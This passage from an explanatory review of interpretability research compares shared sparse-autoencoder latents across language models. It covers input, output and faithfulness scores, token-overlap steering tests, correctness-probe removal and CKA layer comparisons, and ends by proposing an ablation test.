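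The more general measurements agree partially across models. An input score measures how well a latent captures a pattern in the model's input text, and an output score measures how clearly the latent influences the model's output. Between pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. Even a perfect correlation between output scores would show only that the same latents have strong effects in both models, since two latents can have equally high output scores while promoting different words.

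Ognev and colleagues therefore compared the words that each latent promotes. For each of 280 latents, they added its direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This is a lower limit on the similarity in meaning, because the overlap counts only identical tokens. The geology latent, for example, promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 but Chinese words with similar meanings in Qwen3. Some latents did fail, such as those for word fragments, which promoted unrelated tokens in every model.

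Faithfulness, the FADE score based on changing a latent's value, also showed limited agreement between models. Its correlations were only 0.37 to 0.46, far below those of the other FADE scores, so Ognev and colleagues claim only partial functional alignment. Steering is also limited as evidence, since a network may respond to an added direction that it uses little in normal operation.

Usama and Chang removed information from language models' activations to test whether the models used it. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When applied to another model, the classifier was right 66% of the time. They then removed the directions that best predicted correctness. This changed only 1.5% of answers, and 5.5% in a second test on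 problems that at least 10 of 14 models had solved.

Usama and Chang infer that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The evidence that they share it is rather weak, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing this information had little effect, but that may also be because the classifier found little of what matters, or because the models hold the same information in other directions.

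To compare layers, they divided each model at the first layer where a classifier could predict correctness better than chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

The SharedSAE results suggest a less drastic change. The affine maps still worked fairly well at its late layers, and its cross-reconstruction score was only moderately higher at the middle layers. The two studies are hard to reconcile because Usama and Chang looked only at the last token of each problem, while Ognev and colleagues used positions throughout ordinary web pages.

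Shared dictionaries would allow a more specific test of whether models use a latent in similar ways. A researcher could remove latent 17's contribution from every model on the same texts and compare how the next-token probabilities change. If the changes match much better than those from removing other, equally active latents, the models probably use latent 17 in similar ways. If they don't match, the models may still share the information, but a description of what latent 17 does in one model would not apply to the others.
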